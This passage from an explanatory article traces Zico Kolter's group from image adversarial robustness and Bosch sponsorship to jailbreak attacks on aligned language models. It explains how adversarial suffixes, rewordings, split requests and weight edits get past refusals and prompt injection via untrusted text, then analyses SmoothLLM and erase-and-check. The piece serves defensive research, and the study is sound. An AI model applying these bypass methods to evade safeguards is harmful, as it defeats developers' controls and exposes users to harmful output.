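The average over all the networks has to be 50%, because the two networks disagree about every picture and each person's answer matches exactly one of them. But no network stood out, which the design did not guarantee. In a simulation where people's judgments followed one network's predictions, that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, so none of the four came close to placing class boundaries where people do.

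Stronger evidence of a general gap comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, a network's accuracy under PGD was not significantly linked to its agreement with people.

The pictures did not lie inside norm balls around natural photographs, so the networks did not violate the property they had been trained for. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only near real images. Reznik and colleagues also cite research in which images designed to influence adversarially trained networks influenced people too, so the two share some sensitivities. The study tested only networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and it remains open whether training on other perturbation sets, such as learned ones, would bring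 a network's categories closer to those of people.

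## Bosch as sponsor of the research

Part of the money for this research came from Bosch, a German manufacturer whose products include car parts and household appliances. Bosch founded its Center for Artificial Intelligence in early 2017 to apply AI across its products and services. In 2018 the center opened a laboratory near Carnegie Mellon, hired Kolter and began sponsoring research at the university.

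### The 2018 agreement

Bosch announced the arrangement on June 27, 2018. The Pittsburgh lab would be the center's fourth, after Renningen in Germany, Sunnyvale in California and Bangalore in India, and Bosch planned to build a team of up to 20 AI experts there by the end of 2019. It also promised more than $8 million for research at Carnegie Mellon through 2023, or about $1.5 million a year.

Kolter, then an assistant professor of computer science, joined Bosch as its chief scientist in AI. He kept his faculty post and continued to teach and do research at the university. He was also to direct the sponsored projects there and contribute to Bosch's own research worldwide.

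The main sources for these terms are Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018) and a Bosch press release. The two texts are almost identical, and the university's version lists press contacts at both organizations, so they are best read as one joint statement of what the partners intended. Neither is an independent account of what happened later.

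Christoph Peylo, the global head of the center, said its mission was to develop "safe, robust and secure AI for Bosch products and services." Bosch expected the partnership to help all four of its business sectors, which covered transport, consumer goods, industrial technology, and energy and buildings. Bosch also had a hiring motive for working with universities, which trained AI specialists at a time when companies could not find enough of them.

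Kolter was researching provable resistance to adversarial attacks before Bosch became a sponsor, and the announcement listed it among his recent work. His group also worked on control, energy systems and networks with built-in optimization procedures, so adversarial robustness probably received only part of the $8 million. The announcement didn't divide the money among topics.

### Money and people in the papers

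The convex bound, the group's first provable defense, dates from November 2017, seven months before the announcement. Wong and Kolter credited a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2018 version of the paper, they also thanked Frank Schmidt for comments on an earlier draft.

Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen, both at the Bosch center in Renningen, were co-authors of the group's next paper, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. Metzen had published research on detecting adversarial examples in 2017. The scaling paper first appeared in May 2018, a month before the announcement, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Bosch were already working together when Bosch made the sponsorship public. The current version lists Kolter under both Carnegie Mellon and Bosch, but the Bosch affiliation may have been added later.

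Schmidt continued to co-author papers in 2019, working with Wong and Kolter on the Wasserstein attack, and with Kolter and Juncheng Li on a physical attack that fools an image classifier by placing stickers on the camera.

Bosch's funding is clearest in the work on randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues stated that a grant from the Bosch Center for AI supported Jeremy Cohen, the first author, but they did not give the amount or mention any funding for the other two authors. Of the three, only Kolter listed a Bosch affiliation, alongside Carnegie Mellon. Their method was the first to give useful certified accuracy on ImageNet at radii of 0.5 and above.

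The table lists the funding acknowledged in seven of the group's papers. "None" means that a paper has no acknowledgements between its conclusion and its references.

| Work | First released | Funding the authors acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Convex bound | November 2017 | DARPA Young Faculty Award |
| Scaling the convex bound | May 2018 | None |
| Randomized smoothing | February 2019 | Bosch grant to Cohen |
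| Fast adversarial training | January 2020 | None |
| Denoised smoothing | March 2020 | None |
| Learned perturbation sets | July 2020 | None |
| Cayley layers | April 2021 | DARPA grant, for part of the work |

In 2020, the fast-training paper by Wong and colleagues listed Kolter under both Bosch and Carnegie Mellon, and his two co-authors only under Carnegie Mellon. Two months later, the denoised-smoothing paper by Salman and colleagues listed him only under Carnegie Mellon. Three of his four co-authors worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft hosted the code, so Bosch may have had no part in that paper.

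Trockman and Kolter described their DARPA grant as partial support and named no other source. The rest could have come from Bosch, the university or elsewhere.

A missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that Bosch did not fund a paper. In L4DC's *Zico Kolter*, an undated biography on a conference website, Kolter wrote that the Bosch center provided funding for "much of the research in my group." The biography describes him as an assistant professor and chief scientist at Bosch, so it dates from between 2018 and early 2022, when the university was describing him as an associate professor. If the statement was accurate, Bosch funded a larger share of the group's research than the one grant acknowledged in the table suggests. The statement doesn't show which projects Bosch paid for, because the group also worked on other topics.

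### What the sponsorship changed

There is little sign that Bosch delayed publication or kept results private, as sponsors sometimes do. The group published the code for the convex bound before the agreement and kept releasing code afterward. Cohen and his co-authors released their code and trained models, and Wong and his co-authors released the code and network weights from the fast-training paper. The code and weights for *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* are also public.

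Other researchers used this openness. Cohen's comparison of smoothing with the convex bound relied on networks that the group had released in 2018. Within months of the smoothing paper, Microsoft Research, which had no part in the Bosch agreement, had used adversarial training to improve on the paper's results. Bosch's competitors could have used the methods on the same terms.

It is harder to know whether Bosch's money changed which problems the group chose. The move from ℓ∞ certificates to larger networks followed directly from the limits of the 2017 method, which Wong and Kolter had already named as the next problem to solve. Smoothing built on work by Lecuyer's and Li's groups, neither of which was connected with the agreement. In both cases, the scientific reasons are enough to explain the choice. Money can still affect how many students work on a problem and for how long, and Cohen's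 grant is a direct example.

Some of the later topics were closer to a manufacturer's concerns. A sticker on a camera is a more realistic threat to a vehicle than an invisible change to every pixel, and the learned perturbation sets covered fog, blur and changes in lighting. Bosch's sponsorship isn't needed to explain this shift either, because Wong and Kolter had already called for research beyond norm balls in their first paper.

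According to the 2018 announcement, the Bosch center built its own technology with data from Bosch's businesses. The main experiments in all seven papers instead used public or synthetic data, such as handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographs of rooms under different lights.

The available statements contain no evidence that Bosch used any of these methods in a product. The 2018 announcement set out aims. In 2022, Carnegie Mellon University's *A Deeper Commitment to Carnegie Bosch Institute* quoted William Sanders, the dean of engineering, as saying that research with Bosch had benefited both organizations, but he did not name a product or method. Bosch could still have used the methods without disclosing it, since the code was public and manufacturers seldom describe the software inside their products.

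The results suggest that direct use was unlikely in those years. Certifying a photograph with smoothing took far too long for a camera in a moving car, and networks trained on the convex bound misclassified too many unaltered images. In the lighting experiments, the most robust network was only 35.4% accurate under the strongest attacks.

Fast adversarial training was closer to practical use than certified defenses. A company could have adopted it without accepting the drawbacks of certification, but it would not have had a guarantee of robustness.

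Bosch may have gained more from access to people than from particular methods. The agreement gave it a senior researcher, a laboratory close to a leading computer science school, and contact with students it might later hire. It is unclear whether the lab reached 20 experts by the end of 2019. The lab was still operating in 2022, when Christopher Martin, the head of Bosch's Pittsburgh research center, also oversaw it.

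### One person on both sides

Under the agreement, Kolter held a senior position at Bosch and directed the projects it funded. Bosch got advice from someone who knew the research in detail, and the university kept a professor whom a company might otherwise have hired away. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, made both points when he welcomed the agreement. Students gained funding that was due to last more than five years, about as long as a doctorate. The group also gained colleagues at Bosch who worked on the same problems, though Schmidt and Metzen had begun collaborating with it before the announcement.

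A dual role can also save effort. A company that sponsors university research usually needs someone to judge the results and explain them to its engineers, and Kolter could do both himself. He also knew which of the company's problems were open research questions and which only needed competent engineering.

The objection is that the dual role weakens a check that exists when different people represent the company and the university. A sponsor's scientist would normally ask whether the university's work is worth the money, and a professor would normally resist if the company wanted to delay a paper or steer a student toward its own needs. When one person has both jobs, neither side can be sure he will press its case against the other. He also has a personal stake, since his company salary and his laboratory's funding depend on the same relationship.

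Students are in the weakest position. A student who disagrees with Bosch about a topic or a publication date would ordinarily turn to the adviser, but here the adviser was a chief scientist at Bosch. Nothing in the papers suggests that such a dispute arose, though students have little reason to make one public.

The group's papers were about general methods and public datasets, where Bosch had no obvious interest in a particular answer. The conflict of interest would have been serious if the group had been testing the safety of Bosch's own products, or if its conclusions had affected the company's legal obligations. The group also reported weaknesses in its own methods. The mistakes that other researchers later found, such as the overstated robustness of its Wasserstein defense, look like the ordinary errors of a fast-moving field, and none of them favored Bosch in any visible way.

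Bosch is more likely to have influenced the choice of topics, but published papers are poor evidence of this because they don't record the projects a group decided against. Disclosure could also have been more consistent. The smoothing paper disclosed both Kolter's position at Bosch and a Bosch grant, while the fast-training paper disclosed the position but did not mention funding. A sentence on funding in every paper would have let readers judge the conflict for themselves.

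Both organizations were evidently satisfied with the arrangement, since they repeated it in 2021, when Anthony Rowe, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon, joined Bosch as a chief scientist for spatial computing. But both benefit from the arrangement, and their satisfaction does not answer the objection about students or the choice of topics.

### After 2023

The research money announced in 2018 was due to run through 2023. Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2022 that Bosch had given another $3 million to the Carnegie Bosch Institute, a separate body that dates from 1990 and funds research across the university. The institute funded 12 projects between 2019 and 2022 in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and sustainability, so the gift should not be counted as a continuation of the funding for the projects Kolter directed.

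Kolter's personal tie to Bosch appears to have lasted longer than the 2018 commitment. *Zico Kolter*, an undated profile by Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds his research, describes him as "a Chief Expert at Robert Bosch, LLC", the company's American business. The profile also mentions his seat on the board of OpenAI, which he took in August 2024, so Schmidt Sciences must have written or updated it after that date. It does not describe his duties at Bosch or mention any Bosch funding for his group.

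## Why the group turned to attacking language models

The certified defenses of 2017 to 2021 protect systems that choose an answer from a fixed list. By 2023 the most popular AI systems were chatbots such as ChatGPT. These run on language models, networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train these models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and models trained this way are called aligned. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Kolter and Fredrikson, showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that an automated search can make aligned models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Researchers call an input that gets past a model's refusals a jailbreak.

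### Kolter's own account

Five months later, in a talk with the same title as the paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) explained why he cared about the problem. He joked at the start that he had thought he was finally out of adversarial attacks when the subject pulled him back in. If so, he had already moved away from image robustness before he took up language models, and his reasons for the two decisions are separate.

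He had worked extensively on adversarial robustness in computer vision, and he was confident that ten years of research on it had brought little or no progress. He judged progress by whether anyone uses the defenses, and they lower ordinary accuracy so far that, he said, "no one makes that trade-off." The group's own fast adversarial training, at a radius of 4/255, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs by about 20 points.

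By the measure researchers use, Kolter was too harsh. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 had risen from 49% to 71% between 2019 and 2022, and he co-authored both results. His judgment is more credible because he had little reason to disparage a field to which he had contributed so much. But he gave it while presenting a new attack, which would look more important if nobody knew how to stop it.

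Kolter thought the same tradeoff applied to chatbots. About two months before the talk, ChatGPT had started cutting off some answers partway through and withdrawing them. He guessed, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a second model to check ChatGPT's answers, then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use.

Kolter conceded that a jailbroken chatbot did little harm at the time, because the information was already on the internet, and that chatbots probably weren't worth defending. He was worried about language models inside larger systems that read text from strangers. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a web page or email can contain a sentence that the model treats as a command. This is known as prompt injection. Kolter compared it to running code from an untrusted source and wanted heavy investment in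 defenses for these larger systems.

The worry about untrusted text explains his return better than the lack of progress, because ten disappointing years on images would have been a reason to leave adversarial attacks altogether. The image attacks also had few obvious victims. Nicholas Carlini, another co-author of the July paper, said in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that the attack behind the work on image defenses was not a real threat in itself, though it pointed to something fundamental about machine-learning models. Researchers had responded with hundreds or thousands of papers on defenses.

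### Who moved and who stayed

In January 2023 Hu and colleagues released the first deterministic certificates for ImageNet. Three of that paper's five authors, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and Fredrikson, were also among the six who wrote the July paper. Two more of the six, Kolter and Carlini, had worked together in 2022 on certifying ImageNet classifiers with a diffusion model. Only Milad Nasr had worked on neither certification paper. The change probably required few new skills, since anyone who develops a defense has to know the strongest attacks against it.

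Certification work continued despite the overlap. Kai Hu and Klas Leino, the other two contributors to the January paper, published a further improvement with Fredrikson later in 2023. In January 2026 Fredrikson and two co-authors released *LipNeXt*, with certified image classifiers of one and two billion parameters. They justified the work by pointing to driving, medical imaging and malware detection, where failures can have severe consequences. Fredrikson's group had added language models to its earlier work, while Kolter, to judge by his joke, had changed direction.

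Much of the field's research on attacks and defenses also shifted to large language models (LLMs), as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They first released the paper under a milder title and adopted the blunter one in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The July 2023 paper helped to start the general shift, so the shift can't explain it. On the website of Gray Swan AI, a security company that Kolter advises, Zou and colleagues write that their paper set off a "gold rush" of research. The company has an interest in saying so, but the dates support the claim, since two other teams released defenses against this kind of attack within three months. The simplest explanation for both the paper and the rush that followed is the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022, which put language models in front of millions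 of people.

Money does not seem to have prompted the change. An announcement of a January 2024 lecture, University of Notre Dame's *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), still describes Kolter as chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch center, so he had not yet left his old sponsor. Only later, in February 2025, did Schmidt Sciences include his work among 27 projects to support, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. His project studies why an attack developed on one model often works on others, which Szegedy and colleagues had already seen in image classifiers in 2013.

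### Why the old certificates do not carry over

A certificate for an image classifier depends on a perturbation set and a class label, and an aligned language model has no obvious equivalent of either.

A norm ball suits images because a picture within a small radius usually still shows the same thing. Text consists of separate symbols, so a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Some earlier certificates for text classifiers avoided this problem by allowing only swaps from a fixed list of synonyms or other minor edits.

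Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, explain why sets of small, hard-to-notice changes don't fit jailbreaks. The person typing the prompt is the attacker, so the changes don't have to be hidden from anyone. The added text can look like gibberish and can be longer than the request itself.

Rando and colleagues trace the difference to what counts as a failure. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, because "dog" is then the right answer. The attacker has to stay close to the original image so that a changed label is an error. A language model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt, so its attacker has no original to stay close to and can try any text.

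They add that attackers can now change more than the input. Someone with a copy of a language model's weights can retrain it or remove parts of it, and the attack succeeds if the damaged model still gives the forbidden information. Doing this to an image classifier would have been pointless, since anyone can retrain one to be inaccurate.

Harm is also much harder to define than a wrong label. Early studies of jailbreaks searched the answer for fixed phrases. Later ones usually use another language model to classify the answer as harmful or not, which makes the definition circular. Many of these classifiers count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. People without expert knowledge do little better, because they can't tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. An attacker can also split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions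 whose answers are harmless on their own.

Even with an agreed set and an agreed definition of harm, most of the earlier mathematics would not apply to language models. These models are generally transformers, which rely on self-attention, an operation that lets each part of the input draw on every other part. Hu and colleagues tried to extend their Lipschitz certificates to transformers in 2023. Their redesigned skip connections helped, but self-attention was the bigger obstacle because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. They also tried published substitutes with finite Lipschitz constants, but none came close to the certified accuracy of their own LiResNet. Exact verifiers such as α,β-CROWN run out of time even on image networks far smaller than a language model.

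Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internals, which made it the natural method to try on language models.

### A vote over altered prompts

Eric Wong, who had developed the convex bound with Kolter, was by then at the University of Pennsylvania. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) started from the observation that attacks using text added to the end of a request are fragile. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of the characters in the added text reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

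Their defense surrounds an existing language model and needs no retraining:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, for example by replacing them with other characters.
2. It sends every copy to the language model.
3. A separate test decides for each response whether it is objectionable.
4. The system takes a majority vote and returns one of the responses that agree with the majority.

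If more than half of the responses are objectionable, the system returns an objectionable one.

Robey and his co-authors call their main theoretical result a certificate. It rests on an assumption about the attack, which they call k-instability. The added text is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and succeeds whenever fewer change. Let α be the probability that the changes to one copy reach at least k characters of the added text, so that the copy no longer jailbreaks the model. The defense then succeeds with a probability of

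Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where the sum runs over every t from N/2 to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the chance that at least half of the copies are safe.

Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, the attacker wrote the last 100, and the defense replaces 20 characters at random. About ten of these will fall in the attacker's part. If the attack fails once k = 5 of its characters change, one altered copy of the prompt defeats it 99.6% of the time, and a vote among ten copies almost always does. If k is 12, one copy defeats it only 24% of the time, and the vote lowers that to about 7%. (These figures ignore the small chance that a replacement matches the original character.) Voting therefore helps only when each copy is already likely to defeat the attack.

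This guarantee is much weaker than that of Cohen and colleagues, which holds whatever the base classifier does. The SmoothLLM formula requires k, which depends on the attack, and someone who receives a prompt doesn't know k or even whether the prompt contains an attack. An attacker can look for added text that survives more changes, or avoid the k-instability assumption by rewording the request instead of adding to it. Robey and his co-authors describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption that their measurements support.

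In experiments, the method worked better than its theory suggests. Robey and colleagues reported that it reduced the success rates of four kinds of jailbreak, including one that rewords the request, and brought two of them close to zero. An attack designed to get past the defense also did poorly. The defense makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, because misspelled prompts are harder to understand.

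*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to avoid that loss by rewording each copy while preserving its meaning. In experiments on three language models, three attacks and two sets of ordinary instructions, it claims the best balance between robustness and usefulness among the defenses compared. Rewording suits language better than random characters do, but it is harder to analyze. Cohen's radius relies on an exact formula for how much two Gaussian noise distributions overlap, and nobody has such a formula for the possible rewordings of two sentences.

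### A certificate for a filter

Aounon Kumar and his co-authors obtained an exact guarantee by certifying a check on the prompt, which is simpler than certifying the language model's answer. Their procedure, erase-and-check, decides whether a prompt is harmful before the model sees it. Kumar had also led one of the 2020 proofs that smoothing weakens in high dimensions.

Erase-and-check relies on a safety filter, a classifier that labels a text as harmful or safe. The filter is easy to attack when used alone. In one test, twelve adversarial tokens (words or pieces of words) made a filter miss every harmful prompt. Erase-and-check therefore runs the filter on both the prompt and shortened versions of it, removing the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

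The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that the filter recognizes a request P as harmful, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it and the procedure rejects the prompt. For a set of harmful requests, this gives

share rejected after any attack of up to d tokens ≥ share that the filter recognizes without an attack

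With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can add 20 tokens in about 10⁹⁰ ways, but the procedure has to check only the prompt itself and 20 shortened versions of it. Researchers can measure the guarantee by running the filter on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to act as a filter, recognized 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, recognized all 120 requests held out for testing. Both rates are also certified for every permitted length of added text.

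The same argument applies to additions elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. The table is for a prompt of 100 tokens in total. The last column shows the share of harmless prompts that the DistilBERT version accepted in the experiments.

| Additions covered | Shortened versions to check | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One block at the end, up to 20 tokens | 20 | 98% |
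| One block anywhere, up to 20 tokens | 1,810 | 98.3% |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | about 1.3 billion | 99.2% |

For scattered tokens, the average time per harmless prompt rose from 0.32 seconds with a limit of two tokens to 28 seconds with a limit of six, even though the test prompts were evidently short. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions took less than 0.03 seconds in the simplest case and caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts, but this faster version has no certificate.

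Checking more versions also increases the risk of rejecting harmless prompts. For example, removing the last few words of "How do I kill a process in Linux?" leaves "How do I kill". Kumar and his co-authors trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts so it would learn to accept such fragments.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the filter's decision, and "harmful" means whatever the filter recognizes as harmful. The 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed have no certificate.
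- It covers only additions to a request that the filter would recognize on its own. An attacker who rewords the request, or hides it in a story, has not made such an addition.
- The 100% figure comes from 120 requests in the same collection as the training examples. Even for requests of that kind, a perfect score on 120 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%.
- It works in one direction only. Nothing prevents an attacker from getting a harmless prompt rejected.

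Kumar and his co-authors considered the last point unimportant, because users have no reason to sabotage their own harmless prompts. That is true of a chatbot, but in the systems that worried Kolter, part of the text comes from strangers, who could plant a harmful-looking sentence in a document to stop the system from processing it.

Erase-and-check only has to avoid calling a harmful prompt safe, whereas a certificate for an image classifier has to protect every class against being mistaken for any other. Kumar and his co-authors found that, for this reason, their procedure gave significantly better guarantees than randomized smoothing.

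### Harder problems or steady progress

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved to language models. Erase-and-check is a rare exception.

The problem is harder to solve because it is hard to define. Researchers could build certified defenses for images because everyone agreed on what the attacker could change. Rando and his co-authors cite randomized smoothing as an example. For language models, they list training on known attacks, training against artificial changes to the model's internal signals, separate filters, and random changes to the prompt, including SmoothLLM. They write that none of these produces a system whose security anyone can analyze or quantify in a well-defined way. That criticism is fair to SmoothLLM, whose formula depends on an unknown property of the attack, but it is too broad for filters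 in general, because erase-and-check provides a precise, though narrow, guarantee.

Testing a defense has become less reliable too. Against image classifiers, automated attacks that follow the gradient are better than people at finding the worst input, so a researcher could run one and trust the result fairly well. Text can't be changed in the small steps these attacks rely on, and Rando and his co-authors report that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do, so a defense that survives every automated attack may still fail against a patient person.

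Defenses are also hard to evaluate. If a defense filters answers with a model similar to the one that judges them, it can score almost perfectly because both models make the same mistakes. Researchers also have to measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. No single test set covers everything people ask a language model to do. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat an experiment.

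Rando and his co-authors respond to several objections. One is that norm balls were always a toy problem and that researchers are finally working on real security. They grant that this may be true, but recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study small, formal problems on which they can measure progress. Bounded additions to a prompt, as in erase-and-check, are one such problem. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not get every input right. They reply that the same knowledge can appear in too many forms, including answers to a series of harmless questions.

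They also consider the view that companies can get by with several imperfect safeguards at once. They agree that this has protected users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret.

Kolter (2025) was more hopeful in *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, an invited talk at ICLR. He accepted that attacks had traditionally let people get around the rules developers set for their models, but he said there was progress on robustness to jailbreaks, safety measures during pretraining (the first stage of training), and ways to stop others from copying a model by training on its answers. The talk's abstract gives no figures and does not mention proofs.

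Both sides have ties to the AI industry. By 2025 Kolter chaired the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board and advised Gray Swan AI, so he has a stake in the view that developers can make these systems safe. Rando and Carlini work at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Rando and his co-authors allow that newer models are probably harder to attack on average, but they deny that the worst case has improved much, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. The difference between the average and the worst case matters because an attacker can try again. A safeguard that stops 99% of jailbreak attempts is worth using, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.
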